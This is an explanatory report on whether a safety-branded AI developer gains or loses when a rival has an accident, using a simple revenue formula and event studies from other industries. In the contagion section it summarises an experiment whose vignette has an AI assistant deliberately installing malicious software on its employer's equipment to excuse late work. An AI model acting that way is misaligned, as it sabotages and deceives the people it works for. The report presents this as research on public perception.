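# Safety as a selling point and safety as a shared interest among AI developers

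## What does a safety-branded developer stand to gain or lose when a rival fails?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They compete on price and capability, and some also compete on safety. A *safety-branded developer* is an AI company that presents greater care about safety as a reason to choose it over rivals. The term describes how a company presents itself, and critics may well dispute that the company is more careful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example.

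When an AI developer has a serious failure, a safety-branded competitor may gain or lose. Suppose an insurance company uses a model from developer A to handle claims, and a security lapse at A exposes the medical records of the insurer's customers. The insurer still wants its claims handled, so it cancels the contract and signs with developer B, which has spent years telling businesses that it takes more care. B has won a customer through *differentiation*, which means offering something that buyers think its rivals lack. Economists use the term *competitive effect* for a firm's gain when customers switch to it from a failed rival.

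Now suppose that A's model helps someone shut down a regional power grid for a week. The insurer's board may not care much which company made the model. It suspends every AI project, including those using B's models, and lawmakers pass rules that restrict B as much as A. The two developers have a *shared fate*, meaning that one developer's failure harms the others too. B's loss, whether from lower trust in the whole industry or higher costs across it, is the *contagion effect*.

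One event can have both effects. B may win many of A's former customers and still end the year with less business than before, because other buyers have given up on AI.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left after a disagreement about safety. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had clashed personally. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, adds that the founders worried OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products, and finds it ironic that their own company then became one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world. Dario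 Amodei told Kahn that the founders had no idea at first how they would make money, and only later found "synergies" between safety research and what businesses wanted to buy.

Anthropic's account of how its commercial success serves safety is known as the *race to the top*, the hope that one developer's safety practices will push its rivals to match them. City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety* reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, called for such a race at a technology conference, saying that the risks grow as the systems become more powerful. In November 2026, the month Anthropic's shares began trading, a spokesperson told Nolan, who writes for Fortune, that the company had set out to show that careful development and commercial success can go together, and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Under this strategy, safety is meant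 to serve the public as well as set the company apart. If safety brings in customers, rivals will have to offer it too, but their imitation may then erode the first company's advantage.

Rivals may be slow to follow. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, which often cites its own framework as a success of the race to the top. But the essay grants that Anthropic never seems to have claimed that the race would be enough by itself.

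Some people in the field reject Anthropic's safety branding. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day before the shares began trading, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement by critics who think the company's safety image contradicts its attempt to build AI that improves itself. Anthropic says it remains true to its original vision, and it warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI in its own share-offering prospectus. Who gains when a rival fails depends more on what customers believe about a company's safety than on which side of this dispute is right, at least until some event discredits those beliefs.

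### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

"Safety" in the AI industry covers two things that sell very differently. *Product safety* means protecting the buyer and the buyer's users, and includes reliability, data protection and resistance to misuse. *Catastrophic safety* means protecting everyone, whether or not they have ever bought an AI company's products, from very large harms such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes human control.

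According to Kahn, business customers look mostly for product safety. They want a model that keeps company secrets, that users cannot easily trick into ignoring its guardrails, and that rarely makes things up. Kate Jensen, who until recently had been Anthropic's head of sales, reduced this to one question, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A customer who pays for these qualities benefits from them.

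The standard economic account of why firms make safe products depends on that link between paying and benefiting. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets it out. If a company knows how safe its product is, and buyers can also find out and prefer safer products, buyers will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it. A dangerous product also exposes the company to lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its reputation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has good reason to invest in safety.

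The argument weakens when the harm falls on people other than the customer. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it because the victims are not customers who can take their business elsewhere. Catastrophic harm from AI is an extreme case. A hospital that pays extra for a model less likely to help someone build a weapon buys a little protection for the whole world, but its own share of the benefit would never justify the price.

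In practice, product safety and catastrophic safety overlap. Kahn lists bioweapon instructions and leaked company secrets together as examples of outputs that customers believe Claude's guardrails block, and one set of filters may well stop both. To that extent, customers who want product safety unintentionally help fund catastrophic safety. But they do not fund a decision to hold a model back, which deprives them of a better product and mainly protects strangers. Competition has already weakened one commitment to hold models back. Anthropic's original scaling policy promised to delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* describes a 2026 revision under which such pauses no longer apply if the company believes it has no lead over its competitors. A spokesperson said that Anthropic had always expected to revise the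 policy quickly as the field moved.

### A quality that buyers cannot check

Even product safety is harder to sell than speed or price, because buyers have trouble seeing it. Shoppers can judge a coat before they pay for it and a restaurant meal once they have eaten it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced a further category, the *credence good*, whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a motorist who drives away in a working car still does not know whether it needed the new part, or whether the mechanic fitted one at all. As evidence that sellers' greater knowledge affects what buyers get, the paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven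 major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

Much of AI safety is like this, and some of it is even harder for buyers to judge. If a mechanic does too little, the customer finds out when the car breaks down again. But a business that has used a model for a year without a serious incident has learned little about the developer's care, because serious incidents are rare and a careless developer would probably have got through the year too. Buyers can judge reliability from experience, since they notice within days if a model invents facts or ignores instructions. They don't discover weak data protection until there is a leak, and decisive evidence about catastrophic safety would arrive too late for anyone to change suppliers.

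Buyers could rely on experts, but those outside the companies see only part of what they need. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that published information seldom reveals the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. They warn of adverse selection, in which careful developers spend more on safety while less careful ones can make much the same claims at lower cost. They propose independent auditing with access to confidential information, so that competition rewards higher standards and not just better marketing. In January 2026 they judged that the two most demanding of their four levels of assurance were not yet feasible. Some access has opened up since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within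 the company.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a market for credence goods still works well when several conditions hold. One is that either the customer can verify what the seller did or the law holds the seller liable for inadequate work. AI meets this condition only partly, because verification is at an early stage and, according to Brundage and colleagues, the legal standard of care for deploying AI systems is unsettled.

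People who cannot inspect an AI system's safety directly learn about it from accidents. If developer A's system fails, customers may conclude that A was careless, which makes the reputation of B, a safety-branded rival, worth money. They may also conclude that nobody knows how to make these systems safe, in which case B's reputation protects it very little. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how far to rely on a pool of AI systems whose quality they could not see. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Good systems thus lost users to general suspicion. Partial disclosure of quality helped markedly by steering people away from the bad systems. The experiment did not include an accident, and a bank with its own security team may tell developers apart better than ordinary consumers can. Still,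 it is evidence that buyers who lack information do not give good systems the credit they have earned.

### Competing on safety and fearing the same disaster

The case for shared fate among AI developers appears in one sentence of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a very long survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated competition among developers and states as one of the most severe of 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within five years with no new safeguards, and about 7% with practical, cost-effective ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in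 losses.

One anonymous participant, explaining a rating of this risk, thought the industry could easily do a lot to make the race less intense, and that this was in companies' own interest because "developers will want to avoid an AI Three Mile Island" and the public and regulatory backlash that would follow. A reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The participant suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company, owned by the firms it insures, to police one another and set minimum standards, but was less confident about cooperation between countries.

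Only one participant made this argument, and the survey did not poll the others on it. Only nine of the experts reported working for a leading AI company, so the panel is also limited evidence of what developers want. Another participant, writing about the same risk, expected competitive pressure to push firms to release models even when they knew internally that great harm was probable, as had happened in the car and chemical industries.

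The remark about Three Mile Island and Anthropic's statement to Fortune can nevertheless both be true of the same company. A developer can hope to win customers from a rival that leaks data and also fear that the rival will cause a disaster. In September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026), Dario Amodei and his counterparts at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in AI development to focus on safety, even though their companies compete for customers. Calling for a slowdown does not commit a company to one, however, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

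How far competition can be relied on to produce safety depends on which of the two effects is usually larger. Where the competitive effect is larger, a developer earns money by being visibly safer than its rivals, and customers who leave after a failure penalize the developer responsible, which is part of what a regulator would do. Developers are then under pressure to provide mainly the kinds of safety that customers want and can observe. The safer company also has little commercial reason to help a rival avoid trouble.

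Where contagion dominates, every developer has a stake in how careful the others are. Askell and colleagues say cooperation is more likely when developers would all lose heavily if everyone cut corners. But contagion also weakens the penalty for carelessness, because careful rivals bear some of the damage from another company's accident. Each company then has a reason to leave the expensive safety work to the others. Askell and colleagues therefore add that cooperation is more likely when a company gains little by cutting corners while its rivals do not.

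Even a developer that counts all its own losses will leave out much of the harm to others. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed typically rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to AI risks, through lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. They rated users and the general public as highly to extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. For that reason, Saeri and colleagues do not think voluntary action by developers is enough. The experts assigned governments, regulators and standards bodies about as much responsibility as they assigned developers.

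## Under what conditions should a rival's accident help or hurt?

A rival's accident helps a safety-branded developer if the developer gains more from the customers it wins than it loses to general distrust and new rules. A short formula illustrates what that balance depends on, using made-up figures to keep the sums easy.

Suppose again that developer A has an accident and that B is a safety-branded competitor. A share *f* of A's customers leave. Of those who leave, a share *g* come to B, and the rest go to other developers. Distrust of AI in general reduces demand for every developer's products by a share *h*. New regulation may follow, and complying with it costs B an amount *C*. Over the next year, B's revenue after compliance costs changes by

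*g* × *f* × (A's revenue) − *h* × (B's revenue) − *C*

The competitive effect is the gain from A's former customers, and the contagion effect is the fall in demand plus the cost of regulation.

Suppose the whole industry earns 100 (say, $100 billion a year), of which A earns 40, B earns 30 and the other developers earn 30. A then has a modest accident, such as a data leak that it repairs within a week. A loses a tenth of its customers, who account for 4 in revenue, and half of that revenue goes to B. B therefore gains 2, but demand for AI also falls by 5%, which costs B 1.5. No new rules follow, so *C* is zero, and B ends the year 0.5 ahead.

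The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, as they often do in practice. According to EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide for researchers who measure such effects in share prices, a competitor's reaction is typically small because it is the difference between two opposing forces.

### The break-even category loss

B would have gained nothing if demand had fallen a little further. Its gain of 2 equals 6.7% of its own revenue of 30, so a 6.7% fall in demand would have wiped the gain out. This figure is the *break-even category loss*, the fall in total industry demand at which a rival's accident stops helping a firm and starts hurting it. Leaving regulation aside, it equals

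*g* × *f* × (A's revenue) ÷ (B's revenue)

The threshold is low because B wins only a slice of A's business, while a general loss of confidence affects everything B sells.

A developer's size also matters in the formula. A small developer with revenue of 10 that won the same customers from A would also gain 2, which is a fifth of its revenue, so demand would have to fall by more than 20% before A's accident harmed it. With the same *f* and *g*, a market leader with revenue of 45 whose failed rival earns only 25 would gain 1.25, and a 2.8% fall in demand would cancel that gain. A challenger that grows into the leader therefore moves toward shared fate, even if its safety practices and its customers' opinions stay the same.

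The small developer's 20% depends heavily on the assumption that it attracts half of the customers who leave. If those customers spread over the remaining developers in proportion to size, it would get a sixth of them, and its break-even point would be 6.7%, the same as B's. Under that assumption, a surviving firm's size doesn't affect its break-even point. Being small helps only a company that attracts more than its proportional share, which is what a reputation for safety should do if it works. The leader can't benefit as much from this, because it would break even at only 5.6% even if it gained every customer who left the smaller rival.

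Anthropic overtook OpenAI in annualized revenue in less than a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's was $20 billion, according to Begeek's *La folle ascension d’Anthropic face à OpenAI* (2026), and Anthropic's was about $9 billion, according to 吕's *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元* (2026), written for the Chinese business news service Yicai. If an accident at OpenAI had driven away a tenth of its customers and half of them had moved to Anthropic, Anthropic's break-even category loss would have been about 11%. By August 2026, Anthropic was at $65 billion and OpenAI at $40 billion, so the break-even loss for the same accident would be 3.1%.

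OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. In November Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion. On those figures, Anthropic breaks even at 4.3%. Its lead may not last. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, points to OpenAI's consumer business and accelerating revenue, and Ehsan notes a warning in Anthropic's filing that growth may slow.

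Total revenue probably overstates what Anthropic could win. OpenAI earns more than 65% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, according to 吕, while Anthropic earns 75–85% from businesses that connect its models to their own software. A student who gives up ChatGPT is unlikely to buy that service. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports, using data from the payments company Ramp, that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026. 吕 gives Anthropic 32% of the business market for language models and OpenAI 25%, which implies a break-even point of 3.9%. On every one of these measures, Anthropic now has much less to gain from a failure at OpenAI, relative to what it could lose, than it had at the end of 2025.

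### Why a severe accident can reverse the result

A much worse accident at A might drive away 30% of its customers and reduce demand for AI by 25%. B, whose revenue is again 30 before the accident, would gain 6 from A's former customers, three times as much as before. But it would lose 7.5 to the fall in demand, so its revenue would fall by 1.5 overall. The table shows how the two accidents affect everyone in the industry, assuming that the customers who leave A but do not choose B go to the other developers.

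| | Modest accident | Severe accident |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A (revenue 40) | −6 | −22 |
| Developer B (revenue 30) | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Other developers (revenue 30) | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Whole industry (revenue 100) | −5 | −25 |

B can gain even from a severe accident at A. If A lost 60% of its customers and total demand fell by only 5%, B would do very well. The result reverses when, as accidents get worse, the fall in total demand grows faster than A's loss of customers, and there are reasons to expect this. People who would never buy from A or B, such as voters, journalists and legislators, pay little attention to a small leak but a great deal to a disaster, and because they have no supplier to switch, they can only turn against the technology. Severe accidents also bring new rules. Brown, Corbet and colleagues found in *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market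 contagion?* that in the US chemical industry, competitors' shares gained after accidents with fewer than ten casualties and lost after larger ones, although the worst category contained only two accidents.

The effect of a rival's accident also depends on past accidents. Barnett and King (2008) argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a major crisis changes how people interpret later events. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, minor breaches of airline security that had once gone unnoticed made the news and led to calls for stricter and more expensive procedures. For an AI developer, *h* may therefore be small for the first data leak and much larger for an identical leak a month after a catastrophe.

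### What one accident tells buyers about other developers

Buyers also look at the cause. If A's system failed because an employee left a password on a public website, they learn little about B. But if it failed because of a weakness in the way every company trains its models, B's customers learn that the product they are using may fail in the same way.

Barnett and King explain why this is a general problem. Companies count as one industry when customers can easily substitute one's product for another's, and companies that make close substitutes tend to use similar processes. News about one company is therefore, to some degree, news about the others. The similarity that makes it easy for A's customers to move to B also gives them a reason to doubt that moving will help, so it increases both B's potential gain from A's accident and the potential damage to B. Evidence from bankruptcies suggests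 that the damage can grow faster than the gain. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found larger losses among competitors whose share prices usually moved closely with those of the bankrupt firm.

Psychological experiments give another reason to expect *h* to be above zero in AI. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments with about 1,400 participants in total. Participants read about an assistant that either deliberately installed malicious software on its employer's equipment to have an excuse for late work, or behaved normally. In the second experiment, the assistant had a name and was either an AI or a human. The misbehaving AI lowered participants' moral opinion of AIs in general, but the misbehaving human did not lower their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues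 suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are.

Poor performance by one system also seems to reduce people's willingness to use others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. In the paper's experiment, 240 people used a single AI system for several tasks, and even then their judgment of its accuracy carried over only partly from one task to the next. When their estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points lower, they began the next task with an estimate only 3 to 4 points lower.

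None of these participants was choosing a supplier. Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgments of a very broad category, and business customers may well draw finer distinctions. This would matter a great deal to B, because the formula assumes that distrust reduces demand for every developer's products equally. If B's reputation halved the fall in demand for its own products after the severe accident, B would lose 3.75 instead of 7.5 and have a net gain of 2.25. A safety brand can help a developer attract a rival's customers and reassure its own, and after a severe accident reassuring its own may be worth more.

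### When new regulation helps

Regulators often treat all firms in an industry alike. Barnett and King give two reasons for this. A common policy is easier to administer, and regulators cannot always tell good firms from bad ones. When the US government could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup. Such costs make *C* positive for both careful and careless firms.

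But *C* can be negative for a firm that already meets the new rules. Suppose legislators respond to A's severe accident by requiring outside tests before any new model goes on sale. B has been paying for such tests for years, so its extra cost is close to zero. A and the others have to find testers and delay their products, and some of their customers move to B as a result. If those customers bring in 2, then *C* is −2, and the severe accident leaves B 0.5 ahead instead of 1.5 behind.

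This works only if the new rules resemble what B already does. A legislature that wants to calm the public quickly may choose something cruder. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that US regulators had not approved a new nuclear power plant since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. When no company gets permission to build, a good safety record gives no advantage over competitors.

### The value of preventing a rival's accident

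Since B loses money when A has a severe accident, it has a commercial reason to help A avoid one, but a weak one. Suppose B has found a better way to stop thieves from copying a model, and that sharing it with A would cut the chance of the severe accident from 5% to 3%. B would lose 1.5 in the accident and the industry as a whole would lose 25, so the 2-point reduction is worth 0.03 to B and 0.5 to the industry. In an industry earning $100 billion, those amounts are $30 million and $500 million. If sharing the method cost $100 million, the benefit to the industry would be five times the cost, but B would still refuse to pay for it alone.

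B earns 30% of the industry's revenue but would receive only 6% of the benefit, because the customers it gains from the accident make up for most of its losses. B profits from the modest accident, so it would lose 0.01 by making that accident 2 points less likely.

A similar gap appears in a more formal model in which customers don't switch firms. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) describes identical firms that share one reputation. Each firm decides whether to pay for precautions that would rule out an accident of its own. Any accident costs every firm money, and each further accident costs more than the one before. For example, if both parameters that set the strength of this effect equal 1, one accident costs each firm 1.5 and two accidents cost each firm 4.

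Whether firms pay for precautions then depends on how the damage to reputation compares with the net price of precautions, which is their price minus the legal damages a firm expects to avoid by taking them. Every firm pays if the reputational damage is large relative to that net price, and none does if it is small. In between, some firms pay and others rely on those that do, even though all the firms started out the same. Each firm counts only the harm to itself, so in an industry of five it ignores four-fifths of the reputational damage that its own accident would do.

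Free-riding may be worse in AI than in a model of identical firms, because developers differ widely in size. A large developer bears most of the cost of its own accident, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. In the severe case, A loses 22 of the 25 that the industry loses. But a start-up with revenue of 5 cannot lose more than 5 in sales, even if its accident costs the industry 25. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects developers to face a strong temptation to cut corners when competitors would bear most of the cost. Trout works for a company that insures AI products and favors compulsory insurance in the article, but the argument about incentives does not depend on that remedy.

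Firms are likely, but not certain, to under-invest in safety. According to Trout's review of the economic literature, firms selling very similar products may overspend on safety to win customers from one another. Baniak and Grajzl also find cases in which fear for the industry's reputation makes firms take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. This can happen when buyers who leave the industry easily find what they need elsewhere, so that much of the industry's loss is another industry's gain. Where the possible harm from AI is very large, the public has little reason to worry about overspending, since even expensive precautions would be worthwhile.

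### What the formula leaves out

Harm to the public is the most important omission. If A's severe accident caused 200 in damage to people who had never bought an AI product, cutting its probability by 2 percentage points would be worth 4 to them, more than a hundred times what it is worth to B. Courts could in principle make A pay for such damage, which would give A a reason to prevent it. But Trout points out that a company can pay out no more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters.

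Investors may react before customers do. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that companies pay significantly more to borrow in the years around a rival's bankruptcy, though the increase is smaller in industries with only a few large firms. Higher borrowing costs could hurt an AI developer more than cancelled contracts. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion, which it would still owe if demand fell.

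A's accident can help or hurt B's recruiting. Engineers who are ashamed of the accident may apply to B, which would make B's gain larger than the formula implies. Or they may decide that no company should be building these systems. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

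A catastrophe on that scale would leave no customers to win, and the market could not recover. The largest loss the formula can represent is a 100% fall in demand, in which B loses its revenue of 30 and the industry loses its 100. The formula would give the same figures if governments banned AI for a year and everyone survived.

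## What happened to competitors after accidents in other industries?

AI developers have had too few serious accidents for anyone to estimate reliably how many customers leave after one, where they go, or how far distrust spreads to the rest of the industry. Airlines, chemical producers and carmakers have a longer record, and economists have used it to measure how one company's failure affects its competitors. Competitors usually lose a little on average, but some gain.

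### How an event study works

After news of an airliner crash, investors revise their earnings estimates for every airline, and share prices move within minutes. An *event study* compares a share's return around such an event with the return expected without it. Researchers call the difference the abnormal return.

Researchers estimate the expected return from the share's past behavior. Suppose an airline's shares have typically moved by 1.2% whenever the stock market moved by 1%. On the day a rival's plane crashes, the market falls by 1%, so the airline's shares should fall by 1.2%. They actually fall by 3%, which makes the abnormal return −1.8%. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over several days, average the totals across many companies, and check whether the result is larger than ordinary daily fluctuations could explain.

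In their study of US chemical accidents, Brown and colleagues estimated each share's normal behavior from 200 trading days that ended well before the accident. They excluded companies that had other major news within five days of the accident. The 580 competitors in the sample come from only 60 accidents. Competitors of the same company react to the same news on the same day, so the sample provides far fewer than 580 independent observations.

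A competitor's abnormal return is the net result of the competitive and contagion effects, so a return of zero can mean that neither effect occurred or that both were large and canceled out.

Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the effect of passengers switching airlines from the general damage to air travel. They compared each airline's abnormal returns with how far its markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. An airline with no overlap cannot pick up the crashed airline's passengers, so its return reflects only the general damage. Any improvement in returns as overlap increases reflects switching. As an invented example, suppose an airline with no overlap loses 1%, and each additional 10 percentage points of overlap adds 0.3 points to an airline's return. An airline with 20% overlap then loses 0.4%, while one with 50%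 overlap gains 0.5%. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects, so the same crash can help one competitor and harm another.

### The average loss

Lang and Stulz found that when a company announced its bankruptcy, the combined share value of its competitors fell by 1% on average. The loss was significantly larger in industries with heavy debts. AI developers may resemble those industries more than their borrowing suggests, because their commitments to buy computing power work much like debt. But a bankruptcy differs from an accident, because investors may see it as a sign of weakening demand across the industry even if customers have no new reason to distrust the surviving companies.

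Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reviews two studies of passenger numbers, which give more direct evidence than share prices. In Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average. Some of those passengers may have moved to other airlines, but traffic on the other airlines still fell temporarily by 5%, so the contagion effect was larger than the competitive effect. In the United States between 1960 and 1985, an airline that had a crash lost less, the equivalent of 10–15% of a single month's traffic.

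These averages suggest that a developer that markets itself on safety should not count on profiting from a rival's failure. But they combine very different events, and researchers have studied why some failures help competitors and others harm them.

### Severity

In aviation, the effect of a crash on competitors seems to depend on how many people died. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rival airlines' shares gained after crashes with few deaths and lost after large disasters. *The financial market effects of international aviation disasters* reports significant contagion to a broad index of aviation shares, and larger swings in share prices when more people died.

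Brown and colleagues grouped chemical accidents between 2000 and 2013 by the number of digits in the casualty figure, a method they took from Ho and colleagues. The table gives the average cumulative abnormal return over the 30 trading days after an accident.

| Deaths and injuries | Number of accidents | Company that had the accident | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 47 | −3.10% | +0.82% |
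| 10–99 | 10 | −4.01% | −1.20% |
| 100–999 | 2 | −5.80% | −5.05% |

After the two worst accidents, competitors lost nearly as much as the companies responsible. If that pattern held in AI, a careful developer would lose almost as much from a rival's catastrophe as the rival would.

The figures are inconsistent, however. When Brown and colleagues pool all the accidents, competitors gain 2.28% over the same 30 days, which is impossible if no group of competitors gained more than 0.82%, because an average can't be higher than all of its parts. The evidence for a gain after minor accidents is also weak. The gain fails one of the paper's two tests of statistical significance, and the other indicates that more competitors lost than gained, so a minority of companies must account for the positive average.

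*Stock Market Reactions to Industrial Disasters* (Fan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis on 58 explosions at US chemical plants between 1990 and 2017, offers some support. Fan found that competitors lost market value on average but gained when the accident was minor. The direction of the result therefore looks more trustworthy than its size.

The Bhopal disaster suggests that severity alone doesn't determine how much an accident hurts competitors. In December 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 2,000 people. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, followed US chemical shares for the next 20 trading days. Union Carbide's shares had fallen about 32% by the eleventh day. Shares in companies that used related chemicals fell 1.9% in the first five days,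 and shares in other chemical companies fell 1.2%. Those losses grew to 2.7% and 1.7% by the tenth day, but both groups had recovered completely by the twentieth.

Competitors thus suffered less from Bhopal than from the two worst accidents in Brown and colleagues' sample, which had far fewer victims. Distance may explain part of the difference, since American customers and legislators probably react more strongly to a disaster at home. Kalra and colleagues favor another explanation for the recovery. In their view, early news of a disaster lowers share prices both because of the damage and because nobody yet knows how bad it is, and prices rise again as the uncertainty clears. Share prices followed a similar course after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. According to research that Brown and colleagues summarize, they implied a loss of $104.8 billion at first and $68.2 billion six months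 later, once engineers had permanently sealed the well.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the opposite case, because it hurt competitors badly even though there was no disaster with victims to count. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that reduced pollution only during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect on other German carmakers by statistically comparing how sales changed after the scandal and modeling how much buyers would pay for different cars. Buyers' valuations of these carmakers' vehicles fell by $2,057 on average, and the scandal cut the carmakers' annual sales by an estimated 34.6%.

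No other study discussed here found damage to competitors on that scale. An AI scandal could evidently hurt every developer without killing anyone, if it made people doubt something they had believed about all of them. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals*, a study of fraud accusations, supports the view that severity depends on more than casualties. Accounting fraud has none, yet the spillover to rivals became more important as the accusations became more serious.

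### Similar products and shared suspicion

After a company has an accident, its close competitors can gain the most customers but may also face the most suspicion. Researchers have found that some competitors gained and others lost.

Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) noted that little was still known about how financial misconduct affected investors' views of uninvolved companies. *When an industry peer is accused of financial misconduct* (Naumovska and Lavie, 2021) later examined the US software industry in the 1990s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, took action against 16 companies for misrepresenting their finances. According to Todesco, in *It Doesn't Always Hurt When a Company in Your Industry Is Caught*, the study covered 233 listed companies. The accused companies had an average abnormal return of −30.84%, and the others −1.98%.

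The effect on competitors depended on how much their products overlapped with the accused company's. As overlap increased, their losses at first grew, because investors saw them as the same kind of company. Beyond a certain point the losses shrank, because these competitors could win the accused company's unhappy customers. Only the closest competitors benefited, 5.6 of them on average.

The gain was much clearer when Naumovska and Lavie sorted products into 464 narrow classes than when they used 54 broad market segments. Todesco explains that hedge funds and other sophisticated investors use such fine distinctions, and that they bought shares in the closest competitors. Most other investors saw only a software company in trouble and sold software shares.

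Only a handful of companies build leading general-purpose AI models, so all of them might belong to the group that gains. But the comparison with software makes their prospects look better than they are. When a software company falsifies its accounts, customers have little reason to think a rival's software will fail, but if one AI model causes serious harm, they may well wonder whether other models could do the same.

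In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis tracked online complaints about 48 car models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler. Complaints about one model increased complaints about others, including models from companies that had not issued a recall. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and stronger from a dominant brand to a smaller one than the reverse. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* reports that other brands or models shared between 67% and 74% of the effect of negative comments.

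University of Washington's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms rivals too* (2015) reports that online complaints about a recalled car reduced sales of its closest Japanese rivals. Borah and Tellis compared each company's most similar cars, such as the Toyota Corolla, the Honda Civic and the Nissan Sentra. Over six days, the complaints also reduced a rival's market value by an average of $7.3 million, which is a very small loss for a large carmaker. By contrast, a Toyota recall reduced complaints about cars made by Chrysler, the only American company in the study, and raised Chrysler's sales and market value, at least temporarily.

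This conflicts with the software results, in which the closest competitors gained. The conflict may arise partly because Borah and Tellis tracked damage that spread through online complaints, which could miss buyers who chose a Honda without complaining online. But Chrysler's gain suggests a more useful explanation. Chrysler's cars could replace a Toyota, but buyers did not see it as the same kind of carmaker. A company in that position can win a rival's customers without coming under the same suspicion.

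The Volkswagen case fits this explanation. Volkswagen's customers could have bought from other German carmakers instead, but those carmakers shared a national reputation for engineering with Volkswagen. AI developers may also share national reputations. A scandal at one Chinese developer might hurt other Chinese developers and help American ones, and a scandal at an American developer might do the reverse. A safety-branded developer would be best off in Chrysler's position, where customers believe that its models can replace a failed rival's and that it is a different kind of company.

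### Whether the cause looks peculiar to one company

A shared reputation does less damage to competitors if the failure clearly came from something only one company did. At the time of the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide was the only company producing methyl isocyanate in the United States, which may have reassured investors in other companies. Even so, companies that used related chemicals lost slightly more at first than the rest of the industry.

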